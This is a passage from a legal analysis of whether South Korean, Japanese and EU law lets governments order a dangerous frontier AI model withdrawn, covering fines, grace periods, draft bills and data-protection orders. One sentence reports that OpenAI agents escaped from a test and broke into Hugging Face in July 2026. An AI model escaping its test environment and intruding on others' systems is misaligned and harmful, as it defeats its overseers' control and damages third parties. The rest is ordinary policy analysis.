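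No developer needs the ministry's permission to release a model. Article 33 requires a company to check for itself whether an AI product is high-impact before providing it, and the minister's role is to confirm the classification if asked. Article 30 covers government support for testing and certification but does not require a licence. During drafting, the ministry wanted the law to include an "allow first, regulate later" principle. Civic groups objected, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and lawmakers eventually removed it, as Park recounts, but did not replace it with a system of prior approval.

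The ministry might still be able to act before a release. The safety duty applies throughout a system's life, and many frontier developers are already "AI business operators" under the Act because they provide other AI products in South Korea. The ministry could argue that such a company must assess and reduce the risks of its next model during development. If the company had not done so, the ministry could order it to do so before launch.

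That argument would work best against a Korean developer, because its work takes place in the country. The Act applies to work abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in South Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An unreleased model in a California laboratory usually affects neither. Park wrote in 2026 that no Korean model had reached the 10^26 threshold, so the argument is weakest against the foreign developers, who are most likely to build a model the duty covers.

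The National Assembly amended the Act in December 2025 but did not add an emergency power. The changes mainly promote the use of AI by supporting specialists and adoption by public bodies, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### What the law exempts

The Act does not cover AI that is used only for national defence or security and that the government has designated by decree. A dangerous model built for the Korean military could therefore fall outside the ministry's powers. The exemption would not apply if the developer also sold the model to the public, because the model would no longer be used only for defence or security.

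The duties also do not apply to users, and the ministry counts most businesses that use AI in their own work as users, not as AI business operators. Park criticises this reading because these businesses often control how a system affects other people. If a company gave an AI agent access to its customers' accounts and the agent caused serious losses, the ministry could investigate the developer for breaching Article 32, but it could not use the Act to order the company to switch the agent off.

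## How much force does a Korean order have?

An order from South Korea's science ministry is binding, so in legal form it is stronger than a request from the European Commission. But a company that ignores the order risks an administrative fine of at most 30 million won, or $20,418 (TRT World, *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models*, 2026). The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in annual sales, takes in that much in about 32 seconds. The Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million, almost 30,000 times as much.

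### What Article 43 punishes

Article 43 of the AI Basic Act allows the ministry to fine a company on three grounds, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. All three carry the same maximum:

- the company did not tell users in advance that a product uses AI
- a foreign company above certain thresholds did not appoint a representative in South Korea
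- the company did not comply with an order that the ministry issued over a violation

Article 32, the safety duty for the largest systems, is not on the list of duties whose breach carries a fine. A frontier developer that never assessed its model's risks would be fined only if it ignored a later order to correct that failure.

Article 43 sets no daily rate and has no rule on repeated fines. The ministry could probably issue a second order and fine the company again for ignoring that one. Twelve monthly fines at the maximum would total 360 million won (about $245,000), which the developer in the example would earn in a little over six minutes.

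Korean law has stronger financial tools than the administrative fine, the only type the AI Basic Act uses. *A Study on the Reasonable Monetary Disciplinary Measures under the Korean Administrative Law* (Kang, 2009) lists the fine as one of three main monetary measures. The second is a penalty surcharge, which authorities often calculate from a company's sales. The third is a charge that an authority can impose repeatedly until someone obeys, for example on the owner of an illegal building. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts the Act's fines with the EU's penalties of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but that rate applies to banned AI practices and not to model providers.

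No criminal penalty supports the order either, so an executive who ignored a suspension order would not risk prison under the Act. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로* (2026) reports that Kim Hyung-jun, who runs the AI law centre at the National Information Society Agency, a state body, told a meeting at the National Assembly in January 2026 that the Act contains no criminal punishment and that people had exaggerated the legal risk. He was right about companies that break their duties, but Article 42 sets a criminal penalty for people who leak secrets they learned through official work under the Act.

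The ministry can't switch a model off itself. Korea's general law on administration allows an authority to use direct force only where a specific statute provides for it, and the AI Basic Act contains no such provision.

A large developer might still obey, because its Korean customers, including banks and public bodies, would be uneasy about a service that the government had found in breach of a safety law. It may also want government contracts. These pressures depend on how much business the company does in South Korea and would be weakest for a foreign developer that gives its model away.

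### The domestic representative

Foreign companies with no address or office in South Korea may have to appoint a domestic representative. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US government's International Trade Administration, lists the conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | At least 1 trillion won ($662 million) |
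| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | At least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) |
| Users in South Korea | At least one million a day on average over the last three months of the year |
| Earlier disobedience | The ministry has fined the company for ignoring a suspension or corrective order |

The representative submits the results of the developer's safety work, asks the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and helps with the safety measures for high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the Act in doing this work, the law treats the foreign company as the offender. The representative is not tasked with carrying out a suspension and would rarely have the technical means to do it.

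Chambers notes that the government clarified the last condition when it finalised its decree in January 2026. This condition matters mainly for companies too small to meet the first three. If a foreign laboratory with little revenue publishes the weights of a very capable model and the ministry fines it for ignoring an order, the laboratory must then appoint a representative. If it refuses, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) more. A company that has already ignored an order and a fine has little reason to comply because of another fine that small.

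### The grace period

The ministry is not normally using even these powers yet, because its grace period of at least one year began on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration says the exceptions are cases of "serious social harm", such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

The exception is easier to apply after an accident than after a warning. If testers showed in December 2026 that a hosted model could guide amateurs through an attack on a water treatment plant, but nobody had yet attempted one, the case would match neither example. The ministry would have to argue that a serious danger is close enough to serious harm for the exception to apply.

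The minister could use the Article 40 power during the grace period, because that period is the ministry's own policy and does not appear in the Act. That power and the companies' duties are already in force. A company under investigation might object that it had relied on the announcement of the grace period. Korean courts protect people who rely on official statements, but they weigh that protection against the public interest, and a developer with a dangerous model would probably lose.

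Because the period is set by policy, the ministry can also extend it without asking the National Assembly. The period is to last "at least one year", so it will end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and enforcement may start later. One reason for delay is that the ministry is still rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. An official told the newspaper 서울신문 (2026) in September that the internal target for publishing them was January 2027, but that publication might slip to the first half of that year. Companies could fairly ask the ministry not to fine them under guidelines it had only just published, or had not finished.

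Some lawmakers have resisted a longer pause. Choi Min-hee, who chaired the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, said in April 2026 that the law should run for a year before anyone discussed postponing its rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 규제유예 안된다...가이드라인 없으면 기업 위험* (2026). Hwang Jung-a, also of the Democratic Party, had proposed postponing the rules for three years in April 2025, but the Act took effect on schedule.

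### What the ministry has done so far

The ministry has mostly given advice. Its help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, and 212 of them concerned the duty to tell users about AI, according to the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper. Companies had asked the ministry only about ten times to confirm whether a product was high-impact.

The September account in 서울신문 of how the ministry applies the Act mentions no investigation or order. That is weak evidence that there had been none, since the ministry could investigate a company without announcing it. An order against a frontier developer for breaching Article 32 is unlikely, because the government considered in January that no model met the conditions for that duty. The first year is therefore little guide to how firmly the ministry would act against such a developer.

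### Is the law too harsh or too weak?

Industry groups worry more about the investigation than about the fine. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* traces objections to the clause back to December 2024, when the bill passed the Legislation and Judiciary Committee. At a ministry meeting in 2025, a start-up representative said that even a malicious complaint would force a young company with no legal team to divert staff and time to answering officials. Asia Business Daily also quotes a participant who feared that officials would interpret any exceptions as they pleased unless the decree set clear criteria.

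The worry is reasonable for a company of ten people, which a competitor could easily report. It is much less convincing for a frontier developer, which employs plenty of lawyers and spends more on one training run than most start-ups will ever earn. Such a company would lose little time to an investigation, but it might fear having to hand over its test results, or the publicity if officials found a serious problem. Either could cost it far more than $20,000. An investigation may therefore put more pressure on a large developer than the fine does, and the grace period has mostly removed the pressure from investigations.

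Other critics want a narrower law. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticises "blunt regulatory triggers" and proposes limiting the Act's definition of an AI system to systems that raise new problems for regulators. Start-up representatives at the January meeting asked for exemptions for companies with fewer than 50 employees. Neither change would help a frontier developer much, as its systems would almost certainly fall within any sensible definition.

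Civil-society groups make the opposite complaint. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that they called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the government published its draft decree in November 2025. Industry representatives replied that regulation would hurt Korea's competitiveness.

Park partly supports the civil-society view, although he thinks broad AI laws tend to overregulate. He argues that the ministry changed the law's logic through its decree and guidelines instead of asking the National Assembly to amend it. The Act set out to protect everyone an AI system affects, but under the ministry's rules it mainly protects users, which leaves out most victims of an attack.

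The ministry doesn't really deny that the law is light. Kim Kyung-man, head of its AI policy office, said in January that more than 80% of the Act's provisions promote the industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). He described the safety duty as preparation for far more powerful systems in the future, but the Act gives the ministry only an order and a fine of $20,000 to deal with them.

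On frontier models, the civil-society groups have the better argument. Start-ups may well need protection from careless investigations, but the National Assembly could protect them and still set a much higher fine for the largest developers.

### The ministry's own review

In March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry began reviewing it and gave a new study group five examples of possible amendments, according to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026). None would raise the fine or add a power to halt a model, but two would affect when the ministry could issue an order.

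The first would replace the computing threshold for the safety duty with a test of actual risk. Depending on the wording, the duty might then cover a dangerous model below the threshold, and its developer could receive an order for neglecting the risks. A developer can check a computing total against its own records, but it can argue about risk for months. Jeong Ju-yeon of Startup Alliance, an industry group, has said that companies can hardly measure cumulative computing for a whole system and that the ministry should measure it for the model.

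The other would narrow the definition of high-impact AI from systems used in sensitive fields to systems *intended* for use there. That would weaken Article 34, the ministry's clearest ground for stopping a service, because a general model that a hospital adopted on its own initiative would be harder to bring under the definition.

The study group was to draft proposals by June and finish in the fourth quarter of 2026, when the presidential AI council would consider them. Lawmakers have amended the Act on other subjects. Under changes in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy, and people who struggle to use AI receive support, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). An amendment reported in October concerns the sharing of training data, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

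### The bill on high-risk models

The proposal closest to a halt power is a bill that Kim Seong-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed on 3 August 2026. It would give the state a legal basis to designate and manage AI models that could gravely endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks a system for managing high-risk models and the cyberattacks they make possible (안 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

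That account of the bill does not mention a power to suspend or ban a model. "Manage" could mean anything from keeping a register to controlling who may use the model. Korean authorities need a clear basis in statute to restrict a business, so a general power to manage would probably not be enough for a ban. The bill would have to name suspension as a measure and specify when the government could use it.

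Even without a ban, designation could make existing orders more useful. If the bill required the developer of a designated model to pass a security test or withhold dangerous functions from the public, failing to do so would be a violation, and the minister could order the developer to stop the violation under Article 40(3). Lawmakers would also need to add the new duties to the list of breaches that the ministry may investigate. A company that ignored the order would still face only a 30 million won fine unless the bill raised it.

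Designation would also bring forward the argument over which models the law covers, which under Article 32 may not start until the ministry investigates.

The bill was at an early stage on 7 August. Lawmakers had proposed nine amendments to the Act since 22 June. Two were open for public comment, and the other seven had gone to the science and ICT committee. Kim's party is in opposition, so his bill needs support from the governing Democratic Party, although Korean committees often merge several bills into one text. One Democratic bill, which Kim Hyun and 11 others proposed in June, addresses some of the same concerns. It would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

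### Would the government support a halt power?

On 6 November 2026 the presidential AI council adopted a framework for AI legislation. Members of the National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI between the start of their term in 2024 and 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous four-year term. Only 15 of the 477 fell under safety and trust, according to the online newspaper OhmyNews, while 157 promoted AI or its use in other industries.

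Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Companies should be able to predict the rules, and the government should respond at once where there is a confirmed risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights and a clear gap in the law. That response means making new rules, and it does not let the minister issue an order that the current Act doesn't allow.

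A halt power would arguably meet that last test, since the Act has no emergency procedure and the fine is trivial. Its supporters would still have to show a confirmed risk, and for a frontier model that confirmation might come from an attack. The framework also complicates Kim Seong-won's bill, which would amend the AI Basic Act to deal with threats to national security. The Act largely leaves out defence and national security, and the framework calls for separate laws on them. The government could ask Kim to split the bill or move part of it into a security law.

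The council also set up a task force on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The task force is due to propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027, so the government's ideas for the most powerful systems may not appear until then.

In September 2026, after several leading figures in the industry called for a slowdown, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued against slowing development. He wrote that a leading country that slows down is in a completely different position from one still catching up. South Korea had no room to slow down, he said, and should press the accelerator on research while having brakes that work (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*).

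His argument is about how fast Korean developers should work, so it doesn't count against a power to halt a foreign model. If the ministry suspended an American chatbot in South Korea, Korean laboratories could carry on working and might gain customers. The suspension would hurt businesses that had built products on the chatbot, but that harm is different from falling behind in research.

A Korean model would be the harder case. Bae's ministry is paying for domestic foundation models and plans a national frontier model, a project he has promised to speed up. If that model's developer neglected the safety duty, the same ministry would have to investigate the model and order its suspension.

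## Why can Japan's government not order a halt?

None of the 28 articles of Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government order a company to do anything. Under the Act, it can only ask a developer to withdraw a frontier model from the Japanese market, and the developer can lawfully refuse. In November 2026 the government presented an outline of a bill that would add orders and penalties, but the bill has not yet reached the Diet, Japan's parliament.

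### Investigation and advice

Article 16 comes closest to an enforcement power. In the official translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), it requires the national government to study how people develop and use AI, including by analysing cases where wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed citizens' rights. The government is then to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, "or take other necessary measures".

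An investigation under Article 16 depends on the company's cooperation. The Act does not authorise officials to demand documents, enter an office or test a model, and it sets no fine for a false answer. South Korea's science ministry can demand data and send inspectors, and the European Commission can demand a model's weights.

Companies have one duty that sounds strict, in Article 7, which says businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Citizens and research institutes need only endeavour to cooperate. The law firm One Asia Lawyers Group points out in *日本のAI法制* (2026) that this is in effect the only article addressed to companies.

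A company that ignored a request to withdraw its model would arguably breach Article 7. The government could say so publicly, but the Act attaches no other consequence to the breach. A court would also hesitate to find that Article 7's general duty to cooperate obliges a company to withdraw a product, because the article doesn't specify when a company would have to do so.

### Could "other necessary measures" include an order?

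The phrase is unlikely to authorise a suspension, although it looks wide enough when read on its own. A suspension might well be "necessary" if a model could help someone poison a city's water. But under Japanese law, an authority needs a clear basis in a statute before it restricts anyone's rights. Even the cabinet can't impose a duty by decree unless a statute authorises it to.

Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention suspension, set conditions for it or name a minister who could order it. When lawmakers want officials to be able to stop a business, they write that power into the law. Japan's law on door-to-door and similar sales, for example, lets the authorities suspend a company's business for up to two years and lists the violations that justify this.

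The wording of the phrase also suggests that it does not authorise a halt order. The Japanese text joins the list to the general term with *sono ta no* ("and other"), which legislative drafters use when the listed items are examples of the general term. Guidance, advice and information are therefore examples of the "necessary measures", and a ban has little in common with them. The surrounding articles deal with matters such as research funding, shared computing facilities and education, so a power to close a service would be out of place among them.

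The phrase more likely covers steps such as issuing guidelines, coordinating ministries or referring a case to a regulator with its own powers. An official English outline, also on Japanese Law Translation, summarises this part of the Act as "guidance, advice and announcement".

### What may officials do when a company refuses?

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 limits administrative guidance. Under Article 32, officials must keep in mind that guidance works only through the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat a company unfavourably for declining to follow it. If the company asks for the guidance in writing, officials must normally provide it.

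Japanese courts have enforced similar limits. Musashino, a city near Tokyo, used to ask housing developers for contributions to its schools and was prepared to refuse water to buildings whose developers did not pay. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that this went beyond guidance and was unlawful, because developers had no real choice.

The government therefore could not cut a frontier developer's research subsidy to punish it for keeping a model on sale. It could still decline to buy the model for its own offices if it thought the model unsafe, since that would be a judgement about the product.

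The hardest question is whether the government may publish the company's name. The Act does not mention it, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, written by a law firm, says the government may disclose a company's name when it considers this necessary. The likely basis is the power to provide information. Whether a particular announcement is lawful would then depend largely on its purpose. Officials may warn the public that a model is dangerous, but naming a company to punish it for refusing would be the kind of unfavourable treatment that Article 32 forbids.

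Even a genuine warning carries legal risk for the state. In 1996 the health ministry publicly linked a food poisoning outbreak to radish sprouts, and sales collapsed. In 2003 the Tokyo High Court held that the ministry had not needed a specific statute to inform the public, but it awarded growers damages because the announcement had been misleading. A ministry that called a model dangerous on weak evidence could face a similar claim from a developer with far larger losses.

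Publicly naming a business can also attract customers to it. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Osaka's governor published the names of pachinko parlours (gambling halls) that had ignored his request to close, and customers queued outside some of them. In February 2021 the Diet changed the pandemic law so that governors could order businesses to close and those that refused could be fined. A government warning that a chatbot gives unusually good hacking advice might similarly attract people who want to use it for hacking.

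### Why did lawmakers leave out orders and penalties?

Japan deliberately chose not to give its government this power. The government's AI Institutional Study Group, a panel of experts, set out its reasoning in an interim report of February 2025, *中間とりまとめ*. The panel accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but thought they could hold back a new industry. It also thought that rules with penalties would be slow to adapt, because lawmakers would need time to define precisely what was forbidden.

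The panel also feared that new rules would make Japanese companies, which it described as generally keen to obey the law, hesitate over research and new services more than the rules required. It recommended legal restrictions only where companies could not be expected to deal with a problem voluntarily. It argued that even a duty without a penalty would have some effect on companies in Japan and abroad.

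This reasoning is strongest for a Japanese bank deciding whether to use a chatbot and weaker for a foreign frontier developer, which may not share the habit of compliance that the panel relied on. The panel knew that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan. It wanted the law to cover them and suggested approaching them through any Japanese branches or representatives.

The panel also relied heavily on existing laws. Its report lists about a dozen risks of AI alongside any existing laws that deal with them, such as the criminal code for computer viruses and road-vehicle law for faulty self-driving cars. For the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks people can do, the panel wrote "none" in the column for relevant laws.

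The panel said the government should consider whether to regulate AI that seriously threatens life, public safety or national security. But the bill contained no such rules when the cabinet approved it 24 days after the interim report, on 28 February 2025 (EU-Japan Centre, *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, 2025).

According to a Cabinet Office summary, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the law had to address two problems: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about it. In one survey the panel cited, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought current laws made it safe to use. The Diet passed the bill on 28 May 2025, still without penalties. Both houses attached resolutions, listed on the Cabinet Office's page about the Act, but these do not legally bind the government.

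The Act also requires the government to review it in light of international trends and social change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The government relied on this clause when it started work on penalties in 2026.

### Grok in January 2026

The first prominent test came four months after the Act took full effect. People on the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards and curb such images, and sent it written questions about what it was doing to prevent them, according to The Straits Times' *Musk’s Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*.

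Article 16 covers such requests. The Cabinet Office might not have needed Article 16, because officials can give guidance on any matter within their remit without a specific statute. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said that "all possibilities, including legal steps" were open if X did not improve. The AI Promotion Act offered no further legal step, so she must have meant other laws or new legislation.

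Japan deserves little credit for X's changes to Grok. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it on 11 January, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya'dan X platformuna, Grok'un müstehcen içerik üretmesine karşı önlem alınması çağrısı*, and the European Commission was already looking into the matter. By the time Onoda spoke, X had announced that it would block the feature wherever such images were illegal. She complained that people could still make them.

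The episode is a poor guide to how a developer would respond to a request for a halt. Japan asked X to fix one feature that was damaging the company's reputation worldwide. Withdrawing Grok, which Japan did not request, would have cost the company far more in its biggest market outside the United States.

### Does informal pressure work in Japan?

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that a request can stop something dangerous. In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima disaster, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut down its Hamaoka plant, in an area where experts expected a major earthquake. Kan acknowledged that the law gave him no power to order a shutdown. The company agreed three days later and shut down its running reactors within the week.

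Chubu Electric had strong reasons to agree. As a Japanese utility, it needed official approval for its reactors and prices, and it would have to deal with the government for decades. A foreign AI developer needs no Japanese licence and earns only part of its income in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic have Japanese subsidiaries and would probably listen carefully to a minister, but a company with no office in Japan would have much less reason to.

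A request also has advantages over an order. The Japanese government can ask for anything at any time, including that a company delay a model it has not yet released, whereas the Korean ministry must first find a violation and the Commission's interim measures require an apparent breach. If a developer already had doubts about a model, a request from the Japanese government might lead it to halt the model sooner than a formal EU procedure would.

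A developer may refuse to withdraw a model if it thinks the model is safe or expects rivals to take its customers. According to the government's November 2026 draft outline, quoted in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), some companies did not cooperate when the state investigated them under Article 16. The draft does not name the companies or the investigations, and its drafters were arguing for stronger powers, so they had a reason to mention refusals. Still, if some companies would not even provide information, the government can hardly count on one to withdraw its main product.

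Informal pressure also puts the burden on the companies that cooperate. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, told the government that companies taking precautions in Japan would bear a disproportionate burden if the rules did not reach services run from abroad. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said developers' voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for the most advanced models. Established developers may gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, but these rules would also bind Anthropic.

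### The plan to add orders

The government first responded to the new frontier models by seeking more cooperation. In June 2026 it published a draft revision of its six-month-old national AI plan, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft promised closer work with developers and foreign agencies on misuse, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July, with a commitment to keep reviewing the legal framework, as One Asia Lawyers Group notes.

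In August the government was still using voluntary rules for other AI problems. Jiji Press's *ＡＩ事業者は学習データ開示* (2026) describes a draft code on intellectual property that asks developers, including foreign ones, to publish information about their training data. Companies that choose to accept the code must follow each point or explain why they don't.

The government changed course on dangerous models in the autumn. A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October, discussed a draft with orders and penalties on 11 November, and produced a fuller version on 18 November. The group cited growing concern in 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and AI that behaves unexpectedly. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government presented the outline of a bill on 27 November. According to SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진* (2026), a Korean summary of reporting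 by the Mainichi newspaper, the penalties are for companies that ignore the government's requests to correct a serious threat.

Under the proposed rules, the government would first recommend a correction, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026). If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could order the correction, and the company would face a penalty only if it disobeyed that order. Companies that refused a request for a report would also risk a penalty.

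| | AI Promotion Act today | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan |
| Safety | General duty to cooperate with the government | Duty to take safety measures, such as blocking answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons |
| Information | Companies can decline to answer | Duty to report serious harm and answer the government's requests |
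| Correction | Guidance and advice | Recommendation, then order |
| Penalty | None | For disobeying an order or failing to report; amount undecided |

The working group kept most of the 2025 approach. It considers regulating the development and use of AI as such inappropriate, and wants existing laws and guidelines to cover all but the gravest risks. The group calls its proposed penalty "indirect" because a company would be punished for refusing to answer or obey, not merely for having poor safeguards.

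The official text does not yet give a figure for the fines, but the newspaper Nikkei reported that they could reach 100 million yen, about $627,000. That would be roughly 30 times South Korea's maximum and about a thousandth of what the European Commission could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual sales.

### Would the new law allow a halt?

The outline does not directly explain why the government cannot order a halt. The working group's draft of 18 November would let the government issue recommendations and orders about safety measures. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes a broader power to order any necessary measures when the authorities judge that a system poses a serious risk.

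If the bill followed the working group's wording, a developer could argue that a safety measure makes a service safer while it runs, so closing the service doesn't count as one. The government would reply that suspension is the only effective safety measure when filters have failed. Since Japanese courts expect a clear basis for restrictions, the drafters would avoid this dispute by naming suspension in the bill and stating when the government may order it.

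The government would also have to make a recommendation and wait for the company's answer before it could issue an order, which would take time. The outline includes no emergency order like the Commission's. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe might claim a valid reason for ignoring the recommendation. The Administrative Procedure Act would normally entitle the developer to present its case before an order, though officials can skip that step when the public interest requires urgent action.

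Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who presented the outline, has stressed a different aim, which is to ensure that the state can gather enough information about AI in an emergency, according to VOV. That would fix the problem of companies not answering the government's questions, and the government needs those answers before it can justify a halt. The power to inspect companies' premises is still undecided. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, may carry out the technical investigations.

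The proposed duties could miss some developers, because the working group wants them to fall on those who provide "AI services". A developer that only publishes a model's weights provides a file and could claim that this is not a service. A model used only inside its developer's laboratory has no users in Japan, but it can still do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Kyodo news agency, describes the duties as falling on companies that "develop and operate" powerful AI, which might close part of this gap.

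The requirement to have users in Japan also makes it hard to stop a launch. A new company's first model has no users there before launch. An established developer might already be covered through its existing service, so the government could perhaps act before an upgrade. Google asked the working group to avoid duties that apply before a company supplies its AI, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan.

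Some details of the bill on dangerous models could still change, because the government plans a public consultation and must agree the text with its coalition partners. It is also under pressure to make AI easier to use. In November 2026 a separate government council began discussing rules that hinder the spread of AI, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The government intends to submit the bill to the 2027 ordinary session of the Diet, which normally opens in January and lasts 150 days, so a binding order under the Act is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

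## Could other laws stop a model where the AI laws cannot?

Regulators have already interrupted several AI services without using a law on frontier models. Italy's data-protection authority, for example, restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025 under a law that, unlike Japan's AI law, allows binding orders. But a regulator may use such orders only for the purpose lawmakers set. If the developer of the model that can guide attacks on water treatment plants handles users' data correctly and blocks illegal images, a regulator would need a law that allows it to stop the model because of the danger.

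### Article 79 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act itself includes a power to stop AI systems regardless of how capable their underlying models are, but that power doesn't cover the models themselves.

According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a national authority must evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

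The Commission and the other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system broke one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the system too. If anyone objects, the Commission reviews the measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 81* page, every member state must restrict the system if the Commission approves the measure, and the first country must lift the measure if the Commission does not approve it.

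Danger is therefore enough to start an evaluation, but the authority can't order anything until it finds a breach. At the end of 2026 there are few breaches to find, because the Omnibus postponed the strict duties for high-risk uses. A company can fix a breach such as a missing AI label without making its product any safer. The bans cover practices such as harmful manipulation and, since 2 December 2026, tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, but none covers a chatbot that explains how to attack a waterworks.

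Article 82 comes closer because it lets an authority act on danger alone. If the authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk (SpringLex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). But the high-risk category, like South Korea's high-impact one, depends mainly on where people use a system, so Article 82 would not cover a general chatbot.

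An authority might try general product law. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation allows action against a product that is liable to harm its users' health or safety, even if the product breaks no other rule. However, that regulation does not apply where a more specific EU law deals with the same matter, and a company would argue that Articles 79 and 82 of the AI Act do so. The company would probably win, because lawmakers would have had little reason to limit Article 82 to high-risk systems if authorities could already act against any dangerous system.

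### When one company makes both the model and the system

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office holds these powers over most frontier developers' own chatbots, instead of the national authorities. ChatGPT falls to the Office both because OpenAI developed the chatbot and its model, and because the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, as the law professor Steve Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

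National authorities remain responsible for the systems that other companies build on a frontier model, and for some that the model's developer builds itself, such as a control system for a waterworks or software in a medical device. Not every country was ready for this work. Marcelin found that the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

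The AI Office has strong investigative powers. *Article 75a*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows it to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal records, question staff and order access to a system. If the Office finds a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings and then orders it to comply within a "reasonable period". Under the text of *Article 75c*, daily penalties for disobeying can reach 5% of average daily turnover.

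The Act does not make entirely clear how much time the AI Office may give a company. Article 75a gives the Office all the powers in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 79 and its limit of 15 working days. Article 75c creates a separate procedure with no fixed limit. The Office could probably choose either procedure, but both require a breach, so it could use neither against a dangerous chatbot that broke no rule.

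### Orders under data-protection law

Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities can impose a temporary or permanent limit on a company's use of personal data, including a ban. A ban can make a hosted chatbot impossible to run, because the chatbot has to process whatever its users type, and they often type personal information.

Regulators in the EU, South Korea and Japan have acted against AI developers under data-protection law, though not always with an order.

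| Case | Legal step | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Binding order under Article 58 | About four weeks | OpenAI restored access after changing its privacy practices |
| ChatGPT, Japan, June 2023 | Non-binding guidance | No interruption | The service continued |
| Grok's training data, Ireland, August 2024 | Court application, which X settled with a formal promise | Permanent | X stopped using the disputed posts; Grok stayed available |
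| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Binding order under Article 58 | No end date | The app left Italian app stores |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Recommendation, which DeepSeek accepted | 72 days, for new downloads only | Downloads resumed after changes |

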